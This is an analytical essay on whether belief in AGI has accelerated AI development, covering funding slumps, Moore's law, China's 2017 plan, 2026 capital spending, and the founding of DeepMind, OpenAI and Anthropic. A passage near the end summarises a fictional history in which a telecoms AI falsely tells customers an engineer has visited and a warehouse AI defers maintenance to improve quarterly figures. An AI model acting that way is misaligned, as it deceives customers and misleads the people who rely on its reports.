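If belief speeds up AI by attracting money, a loss of belief should slow it down. The best-known loss of confidence came in Britain in 1973, when the Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. Researchers had made large promises. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Lighthill found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

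Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that looks ahead by trying every sequence of options soon has too many to check. If there are 30 options at each step, looking ten steps ahead means checking about 590 trillion sequences, and one more step multiplies that by 30. Methods that solved toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones, and faster computers helped only a little.

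The council cut its support for AI to a few universities. In the United States, Congress had already pressed the Defense Department to fund work with a clear military use. DARPA became more sceptical of AI and let its speech-understanding programme lapse in 1976, although Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, had met the programme's target of understanding sentences from a thousand-word vocabulary. Sceptical funders evidently abandoned some working methods along with many unsuccessful ones.

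A second collapse followed the boom of the 1980s. The market for expensive computers designed to run AI programs collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. That November, Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office that ran Strategic Computing and cut its spending on AI.

Research continued through both slumps, often under other names or on budgets too small to attract attention. At Edinburgh, which Lighthill's report had hit hard, David Warren wrote an efficient compiler for Prolog in 1977, and five years later Japan built its national project around that language. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure still used to train most neural networks, and in 1989 Yann LeCun used it at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network with a long-lasting memory,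 which companies later used for speech recognition and translation.

The slumps may have delayed progress less than the size of the cuts suggests. Suppose a collapse halved research spending for seven years. By the growth formula in the last section, the field would have lost about two years of progress with λ at 0.5, or about eight months with the lower value in *GATE*, 0.14. Chips kept improving throughout, which would have let researchers recover part of either loss. However, the formula treats all research money alike, and the slumps may have done more damage than it implies by discouraging students who saw no career in the field.

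### Moore's law

Chipmaking is a long and successful example of an industry planning around a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in the magazine *Electronics* that the number of components on the most economical chip had grown "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year". He predicted that at this rate a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. That year he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, and the industry stayed close to that pace for decades.

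In the 1990s Moore said of his forecast that "once something like this gets established, it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling ...", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Coordination was probably as important as the fear of falling behind. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, light sources, chemicals and design software from separate suppliers, and a supplier that is ready two years early has spent money on equipment nobody can use yet. From the early 1990s the American industry, and later an international group, published roadmaps showing all the suppliers what would be needed and when.

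The objection is that physics and demand would have produced much the same curve without the forecast. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that as transistors shrink, they can switch faster while the power used by each square millimetre of chip stays about the same. Each generation of chips was faster and cheaper to run, and customers bought it for those reasons. Other technologies have also improved steadily without a famous forecast to guide them. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by roughly 20 percent for every doubling of the total number sold.

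The stall in clock speeds supports the objection. In the mid-2000s, transistors became so small that they leaked current, and chips could no longer run faster without overheating. Clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles a second, even though the industry had expected them to keep rising. The industry's expectations did keep the number of transistors growing, but this took increasing effort. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

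Without Moore's forecast, the chip industry would probably have hired somewhat fewer people, and somewhat later, so the forecast deserves some credit for the pace. But Moore had data from working chips before anyone planned around his forecast, and each new generation of chips earned the revenue to pay for the next. Companies already had good reasons to invest, and the forecast helped them decide when.

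### China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion.

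In the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science. Lee wrote that over 280 million people in China had watched the match. AlphaGo's second famous victory, over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, came only two months before a national plan appeared, too late to have prompted it.

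Even the first match influenced the plan less than the story suggests. The government had named AI as a priority in its Internet Plus policy of July 2015, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began studying a national AI strategy that same year. In October 2016 the White House published reports on AI, which Chinese planners read closely. AlphaGo probably helped officials who already favoured AI to win support from top leaders, and may have brought the plan forward by months, but China would probably have adopted one anyway.

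Money followed the plan. In 2018 the city of Tianjin alone announced a fund of 100 billion yuan, though Chinese cities often announce more than they spend. Official figures put the core AI industry at more than 500 billion yuan in 2023, well above the plan's target of 400 billion for 2025. Officials can meet such a target partly by counting more companies as AI companies, so meeting it is weak evidence of capability.

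Chinese developers did become some of the world's best, but it is hard to tell how much the plan contributed. A hedge fund, not the state, funded DeepSeek, whose models startled American investors in January 2025. But DeepSeek hired mainly from Chinese universities, which had expanded their AI teaching with government encouragement. Those graduates may prove to be the plan's most useful contribution, which would fit the earlier estimate that researchers are harder to add than money.

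### The boom since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within two months Microsoft announced a further $10 billion for the company, and in April 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion. The sums invested since ChatGPT's release are far larger than in any earlier AI boom.

Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to put more than $720 billion into capital spending in 2026. This is nearly three times as much as two years earlier, or growth of about 70 percent a year. The companies also raised their plans during the year, according to figures collected by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

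| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, they spend the cost of the whole Strategic Computing programme in about eleven hours, or a day and a half if that cost is tripled to allow for inflation. Microsoft would have spent more, but outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which kept it from turning the money into computing power, so it cut its plan by $5 billion in October.

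Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion. All of the five companies except Microsoft spent more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

The companies that sell AI models are growing quickly from a smaller base. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss was larger than its revenue. Landymore (2026) reports a loss of $10.9 billion in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* and $13.5 billion in a December article, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The lower figure probably leaves out some costs, since Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue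 hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, describes the losses as adjusted.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the same quarter, 45 percent more than in the one before, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported quarterly sales of $115.8 billion that month, double those of a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). These revenues can't simply be added up, because part of what customers pay Anthropic goes to cloud companies for computing, and part of that goes to Nvidia for chips.

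### AGI or present revenue?

A rough calculation shows how much the spending depends on AGI. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to forty years. Suppose $730 billion of spending had the same mix and data centres last twenty years on average. The assets would lose about $92 billion in value each year, and investors would need another $73 billion a year for a 10 percent return. If running costs took half of all revenue, the owners would need about $330 billion in revenue a year to cover both.

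That is about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the third quarter, at an annual rate. The comparison overstates the gap, because cloud companies have many other AI customers and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Even so, present revenue from AI models would not pay for one year of this construction, and the companies expect to spend more in 2027. But $330 billion is less than 1 percent of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers earn, so an investor who expects AI to take over a small part of that work can justify the spending without believing in AGI.

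The companies' explanations mostly fit this reading. Amazon's managers told investors that they expect their cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 as customers move more work to it. Fitzgerald found no mention of "superintelligence" in Amazon's or Google's results. Executives have good reason to talk to shareholders about revenue, so this doesn't prove they are indifferent to AGI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly would be worse if superintelligence came early.

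Belief in AGI has a larger role at the laboratories and among their backers. OpenAI used to advise investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would have after AGI. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wants the company to become the leading provider of "artificial super intelligence". The venture capital firm Sequoia announced in January 2026 that AGI had arrived, based partly on a chart of AI's progress by the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its share sale, gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

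In Mowshowitz's reading of the rest of that filing, Anthropic is betting on its core plan, which is to use its models to build better ones, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, about twelve years' revenue at the third-quarter rate. That commitment would look manageable if revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, which would more than quadruple it in a year, but it would be ruinous if growth stopped. Growth has already faltered at OpenAI, where, according to Landymore, November revenue was no higher than two months before and about 20 percent below what the company had hoped for.

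Investors' reactions to bad news give another clue to what they believe. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at a far lower reported cost, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value. Anyone investing mainly in the arrival of AGI might have welcomed the news, because cheaper training brings it closer. The sellers seem to have worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips. Shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell, while shares in Meta, which buys chips and gives many of its models away, rose by about 2 percent.

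But within two weeks Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon had all confirmed or raised their spending plans, and Nvidia's shares reached a new high within six months. The companies reasoned that if AI became cheaper, people would use more of it. Their revenue has since borne out this belief about demand, which would have been reasonable with or without AGI.

On 30 October 2026, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of the latest spending figures and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that investors were worried about cash. If shareholders were counting on AGI within a few years, a quarter or two of negative cash flow should not have worried them much.

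Present sales therefore justify part of the spending, and expected fast growth in sales of AI products justifies most of the rest. Belief in AGI matters most for the laboratories' long commitments and for the companies that fear being late. It may also make investors more confident of the growth, since someone who expects machines to do most intellectual work will not expect sales to level off soon. Nobody has found a way to separate that influence from the effect of the sales figures.

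### The "deep hype" argument

Belsunces Gonçalves gives belief a much larger role, describing AGI as "deep hype", which promises a new stage of civilisation at an uncertain date. Investment can therefore continue for years without the promise being tested, whereas ordinary hype about a product collapses when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves also counts nuclear fusion and quantum computing as deep hype.

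Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Some concern the technology itself, such as what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. Others concern its consequences, including those for jobs, the balance of power between countries and the survival of humanity. Promoters can describe AGI as imminent when they want money and as distant when someone asks for results. Fears about AGI sustain its promise as much as hopes do. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that deep hype drives investment "often without delivering tangible progress".

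AI's results in 2026 are hard to reconcile with that last claim. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirmed that computers had checked every step of the proof. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many other results in computer science depended, as described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026). Anthropic also now makes an operating profit on $16.8 billion of quarterly sales, which weakens the argument that AGI has no clear path to profit, though OpenAI's losses are still consistent with it.

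Several promises that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes could also be checked. In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and companies now pay for them in large numbers. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026. That year is nearly over, and people still disagree about whether Amodei was right because they disagree about what counts as AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves has a strong case here, since nobody can hold a company to a promise of AGI until the company defines the term.

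The comparison with fusion is another difficulty for the argument that vague and distant promises are enough to sustain investment on this scale. By mid-2025 private fusion companies had raised about $10 billion in total, less than the four technology companies now spend in a week. AI attracted more because each generation of models could do things the previous one couldn't, and customers paid for them. Uncertainty about AGI may have kept investors interested between those results, but it can't explain why they committed so much more to AI than to other distant goals.

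### Why some of the money produced progress

Chipmakers and language model developers knew roughly what the next increase in spending would buy. Chipmakers had Moore's law, and in 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut a standard measure of prediction error by about 11 percent, a pattern they had tested over many orders of magnitude, starting with models cheap enough for a university. Lower error did not guarantee any particular ability, but in practice larger models could usually do more.

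Japan's planners also had a target, set in inferences per second, but they lacked evidence that more inferences made a machine better at understanding speech or recognising a face. Strategic Computing had the same weakness on a larger scale, because it depended on several technologies maturing together. Faster chips were little use to a vehicle whose software couldn't tell a road from a shadow.

The ability to change methods also helped. The Fifth Generation project committed to logic programming and special-purpose machines for ten years, and it had little else to offer by the time commercial chips had overtaken its machines. The developers of language models have changed their methods repeatedly since 2020 and can see within months whether customers prefer the result. Revenue has also made them less dependent on belief than a government programme with no customers, which lasts only as long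 as its sponsors have faith in it.

These comparisons probably exaggerate what the money achieved. Investors prefer technologies that are close to working, so chips and language models might have advanced quickly on smaller budgets, and AI in the 1980s might have failed on larger ones. The funding collapses are further evidence, since researchers found several of the most important methods during them, though they could not show what those methods could do until they had far more data and computing power.

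Persuasion has the best chance of speeding up AGI when small experiments suggest that a method will improve with scale, but no product yet earns enough to pay for the next step. OpenAI was in that position from 2019, when Microsoft invested its first $1 billion, until the release of ChatGPT. In 1982, by contrast, belief was so far ahead of the evidence that it raised a great deal of money for methods that did not lead to intelligent machines. In 2026, people believe mostly because of results and revenue, so one more enthusiast makes little difference.

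## Did belief in AGI create the leading laboratories?

The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic thought AGI was possible, and would have had little reason to start their laboratories otherwise. All three began without a product to sell. OpenAI could accept Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 because its founders had started the laboratory four years earlier. It is less clear who persuaded the three laboratories' founders and funders, or how soon somebody else would have done the same work.

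### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders believed in AGI before they had any investors. Shane Legg had worked on it at a New York start-up around 2000 and later suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to the start-up's founder, Ben Goertzel. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, had wanted to build intelligent machines since his teens.

Yudkowsky probably influenced how Legg thought about the dangers of AGI. The two argued online in 2006 about whether anyone could prove that an AI would be friendly to people. Two years later, Legg's doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines won a $10,000 prize from Yudkowsky's institute. *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, the Washington Free Beacon's review of Keach Hagey's 2025 biography *The Optimist*, gives Yudkowsky too much credit by describing him as "regarded as the founder" of the AGI field.

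Yudkowsky's more practical contribution was to introduce Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who was already paying for much of the institute's work and for its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the conference in August 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Alton's *The end is nigh* lists the introduction among the signs of Yudkowsky's influence.

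Without Thiel's investment, DeepMind might have started in earnest two or three years late. Few investors in 2010 would have paid for AGI research with no product in sight, but DeepMind might have found one after AlexNet's success in 2012. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Geoffrey Hinton and two students. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million, shortly after one of DeepMind's programs had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, whereas Thiel had invested before there was any such demonstration.

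### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of machines far more capable than people. It drew partly on Yudkowsky's work. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book that August. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it in a February 2015 blog post, where he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

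On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" inside Y Combinator. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and suggested starting with a team of seven to ten people. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

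These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and they are better evidence than what the founders said later. They show two people who already thought AGI was feasible and worried mainly about who would control it. Altman's argument also depends on AGI coming regardless. If he was right, OpenAI could change who built it but could do little to change when it arrived.

Musk gave a simpler explanation when he testified in April 2026: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page, Google's co-founder, meant someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

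The dates don't fit this story well. The New York Times placed the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015, after Altman had proposed a rival to Google. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013, so it could have been a cause, but Musk didn't act for another two years. Musk was also trying to show a jury that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. The jury rejected his claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), though the verdict doesn't show why he gave the money.

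Musk's private messages show that he feared DeepMind's progress, though they don't confirm the anecdote. In February 2016 he told OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". DeepMind did not build AGI in that time, so his forecast was probably far too optimistic, but it was part of the reason he funded OpenAI.

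### What belief paid for at OpenAI

Before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Greg Brockman, another founder, planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk said the figure had to be much bigger "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to company figures that Fortune (2024) reported. The total was roughly an eighth of the announced sum, and it included $30 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, pledged in 2017.

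Belief in AGI also helped OpenAI hire people for less than they could earn elsewhere. It first offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year, and added $100,000 the day after the launch because DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. Brockman told Musk that one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Even with the Y Combinator shares that OpenAI added, joining meant a large pay cut for him. Recruits also liked the promise to publish research and the chance to work with Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet. But Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 at Facebook, worried about the pay cut and stayed there.

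Altman and Musk both take credit for recruiting Sutskever from Google. Altman says he "stalked" Sutskever at a conference and caught him in a hallway, as Dyos reports. Musk testified that after he recruited Sutskever, Page never spoke to him again, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The emails suggest both were involved, since on launch day Musk was still asking Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes".

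OpenAI soon needed more money than donors gave. OpenAI says its researchers realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that they had reason to believe AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Musk left in 2018 and later wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and its executives had reasons that did not depend on AGI. That June its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training large models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Bill Gates was the last to be persuaded. A robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube did not impress him, because he wanted a system that could read books and answer questions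 about them. In April 2019 OpenAI's researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged version of the language model GPT-2, and he dropped his objection.

So donors gave OpenAI its first $135 million or so, and its early staff joined, because they believed in AGI. Microsoft invested the next billion because of a demonstration and its fear of falling behind Google. But OpenAI could not have given the demonstration without the earlier donations.

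### Altman's praise for Yudkowsky

In a Twitter post in February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had interested many people in AGI, and had helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion. He added that it was possible that Yudkowsky would at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Farrell (2025) puts this more strongly in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writing that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize.

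Altman was teasing an opponent, and it is also convenient for the head of OpenAI to credit the best-known critic of AGI with speeding it up. His claim about DeepMind is supported, because the introduction to Thiel did take place. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. In their surviving 2015 emails, Altman and Musk mention Google and DeepMind repeatedly but never give Yudkowsky as a reason for starting OpenAI. A list of guests at an early planning dinner that year includes Musk, Sutskever, Brockman and the researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano, but nobody from Yudkowsky's institute. His influence on the decision probably came through his writing and Bostrom's book.

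In 2021 Yudkowsky blamed Musk for wrecking humanity's chances of survival with the launch of OpenAI, which he thought had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among AI researchers. If both men are right, Yudkowsky helped convince people that AGI was possible and important but failed to persuade them not to build it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders already believed AGI was feasible when they started the company. Amodei had joined OpenAI in 2016 and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his colleagues had measured the scaling laws that made larger models look like a good investment. The founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Hao describes a dispute over safety and Altman's honesty, as well as a wish for more control.

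Distrust had already made them likely to leave, and the scaling laws led them to do so sooner. The laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so a new company had to start soon or be priced out. One of the people who left told Hao, "we're on a clock".

Anthropic's first investors came largely from the network of people worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had also backed DeepMind, led a $124 million round in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round in April 2022. Both were connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. The two rounds raised $704 million before Anthropic had a product on sale, about five times what OpenAI had raised as a non-profit.

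But this money probably did less to speed up AGI than the smaller sums that started OpenAI. By 2021 OpenAI was already training large models with Microsoft's money, and most of Anthropic's founders would presumably have continued similar work there. Anthropic also had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Any acceleration would have come mainly from competition and from investors who would not have given the same money to OpenAI.

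### The case that the founders sped AGI up by years

The case for a large acceleration rests on how slowly everyone else moved. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind all the leading language models, in 2017. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, later urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the proposal until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for.

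Even inside OpenAI, many people doubted that scaling would work. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once, at a time when doctoral students at leading universities considered ten chips a luxury. Some of his colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported him, for different reasons.

A critic in the AI-safety movement has used this history to argue that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development from the start. In 2017 some of them helped publish a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. They also made language models much larger and published the scaling laws. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", and thinks the founders removed most of the obstacles.

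Amodei's group said it made these choices because other companies would soon have built such models anyway and safety researchers needed capable models to study. Some people at OpenAI also wanted to use up the computing overhang early, so that later progress would be less sudden. The critic calls the article unbalanced and acknowledges that Sutskever and Alec Radford, who created the first GPT, were also behind the scaling. They might have continued more slowly without Amodei, in which case his group's share of the acceleration would be much smaller than OpenAI's.

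The estimate depends heavily on how much a company without a strong belief in AGI would have spent on a single model. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the computing for GPT-3 would have cost about $4.6 million at 2020 prices. The table assumes that nobody else would have risked that much and that everyone waited for the price to fall. It uses the earlier overhang rates, with computing per dollar rising 27.5 percent a year and, where algorithms also improve, the computing needed halving each year.

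| The most anyone else would have spent | Delay if chips and algorithms both improve | Delay if only chips improve |
|---|---|---|
| $4.6 million or more | None | None |
| $1 million | 1.6 years | 6 years |
| $100,000 | 4 years | 16 years |

The estimates therefore range from no delay to well over a decade. The longest delay would require that no company invests even $1 million in a language model and nobody improves the algorithms for sixteen years, which is very hard to believe after AlexNet. A delay of one to four years is much easier to defend.

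### The case that they made little difference

Most of what GPT-3 needed came from people who were not trying to found AGI laboratories. Hinton's students trained AlexNet at the University of Toronto on two graphics cards made for video games. Google researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation. Two of their colleagues had shown in 2015 that a network learns other language tasks better if it first learns to predict text. Several groups published stronger versions of this idea in 2018, within months of the first GPT.

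Researchers outside OpenAI also helped discover scaling. In January 2017 a Google team described a network with up to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), of which it used only a small part at a time. That December researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell predictably as they added data. OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws two years later.

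Sutskever also had the idea before he joined OpenAI. In a 2014 talk, while at Google, he said that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big network on a big dataset. He might have made the same argument inside Google if Altman and Musk had never approached him.

Google also had the money to train a GPT-3 at any time. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $27.6 billion on research and development in 2020, or $4.6 million about every hour and a half. Google needed only someone senior enough to divert the chips from other projects, and that person might have appeared in 2021 or in 2025. OpenAI's researchers told Musk in 2017 that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that running many experiments at once was much less useful. A large company with hundreds of researchers competing for chips tends to run many at once.

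A technique can be within reach for years before any organisation puts most of its resources behind it, which weakens the case for a small effect. Solar cells worked in the 1950s, but governments still cut support for solar power sharply in the 1980s, when oil became cheap again.

### A world without the founders

One fictional history imagines AI in a world where nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. AlexNet still happens, but companies buy the chips and refit their data centres years later than they really did. Transformers still come out of machine translation. The first large language models are somewhat better than GPT-2 and appear as a dull feature of cloud services, which businesses use to answer customers and negotiate with suppliers.

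Nobody in this world talks about making the models much bigger. Hobbyists are the first to try, using copied datasets, and they see large improvements but run out of money. The big companies quietly adopt the idea. By then computing is so cheap that a model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars, while the real one cost $100 million or more. At the start of 2027, companies are spending billions on models and using chips several years newer than those that trained the real GPT-4. Progress has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

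The last stage of development is also less careful, because without a safety movement, companies treat failures as faults to patch one at a time. A telecoms company's AI closes complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has visited. An AI that manages warehouse robots puts off maintenance until after the quarterly figures. By the time people ask what happens if the models become generally capable, the models already run much of logistics and finance.

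The story's author says that none of it is evidence, and offers it to correct another fiction, in which removing Yudkowsky simply gives the world more time. It does that well, but its account of the catch-up is less convincing because it depends on a lucky change in the supply of chips. During the pandemic, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms, so production can expand much faster than it has in reality. Years of weaker demand for AI chips might instead have left the industry with fewer factories. By the arithmetic used earlier, better chips and algorithms make up for only part of a late start. To make up for nearly all of it, as in the story, a laboratory would also need a much bigger budget than the early starters had.

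### What Google did with its language models

Google is the best guide to what would have happened without OpenAI, because it had the techniques, the chips and the money. In October 2019 it published T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained with about a tenth of the computing that GPT-3 would use. The computing used to train the largest models was then doubling about every six months. At that pace, Google would have reached the scale of GPT-3 around mid-2021, a year after OpenAI.

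Google took a little longer and went further. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, which used about eight times as much computing as GPT-3. So Google was willing to train very large models before ChatGPT, and Hao's account probably makes the company sound more passive than it was. But T5 came after GPT-2 and PaLM came after GPT-3, so neither shows what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed.

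Google was much slower to release its chatbots. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but kept both from the general public. Two of the leading researchers behind them left in 2021 to start their own company. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out and more than three years after it described Meena. This quick release after a long wait suggests that Google had held back mainly out of caution about its reputation and its search business. OpenAI therefore probably sped up the arrival of the first popular chatbot more than it sped up the arrival of the first large model.

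Releasing a chatbot matters for AGI because a popular one brings in revenue and investors, and the boom in spending began with ChatGPT. If Google had kept training larger models privately, research would have continued, but on one company's budget. Even then, researchers leaving Google could have released a chatbot themselves. Some did so with Character.AI in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

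Google's internal requests for computing time from 2017 and 2018, before GPT-2, could narrow the range further. They would show whether anyone there asked to train a much larger language model and, if so, why managers refused. If managers doubted it would work, OpenAI's conviction was rare and the acceleration was probably large. If they were only waiting for the next generation of chips, the acceleration was small.

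A reasonable guess from the public evidence is that the founders of these laboratories brought large language models and the boom that followed forward by one to three years. AGI itself would then arrive between about five months and a little over two years sooner, since a late starter could have made up some of the lost time. Most of that effect would come from OpenAI's decision to put so much of its computing into one model while richer companies were spreading theirs over many projects.

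## Do warnings and measurements speed AGI up too?

Altman warned in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity, and within months he proposed building it. People who warn that AGI is dangerous usually also say that it is powerful and near, and a listener can believe those two claims without wanting anyone to slow down. Measurements of AI's progress raise a similar problem, because a chart that alarms safety researchers may also encourage investors.

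### What listeners take from a warning

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a 2023 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described how a warning can go wrong. To make a friend worry about AI, someone argues that it could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The speaker starts with AI's power, because the friend won't care about the danger without first believing AI could be that powerful. But the power is easier to understand than the danger, so the friend may be convinced only of the power, decide that the right people or the right country must build AI first, and go to help them.

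Karnofsky calls this the competition frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI, and contrasts it with the caution frame, which focuses on the risk that everyone loses because the builders rushed. He expects the competition frame to win too often, and worries most about national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries. He wrote that he had seen something like this happen "in multiple significant instances" but gave no examples, so nobody can check how common it is. Altman's 2015 emails fit the pattern, although he also believed that nobody could stop AI.

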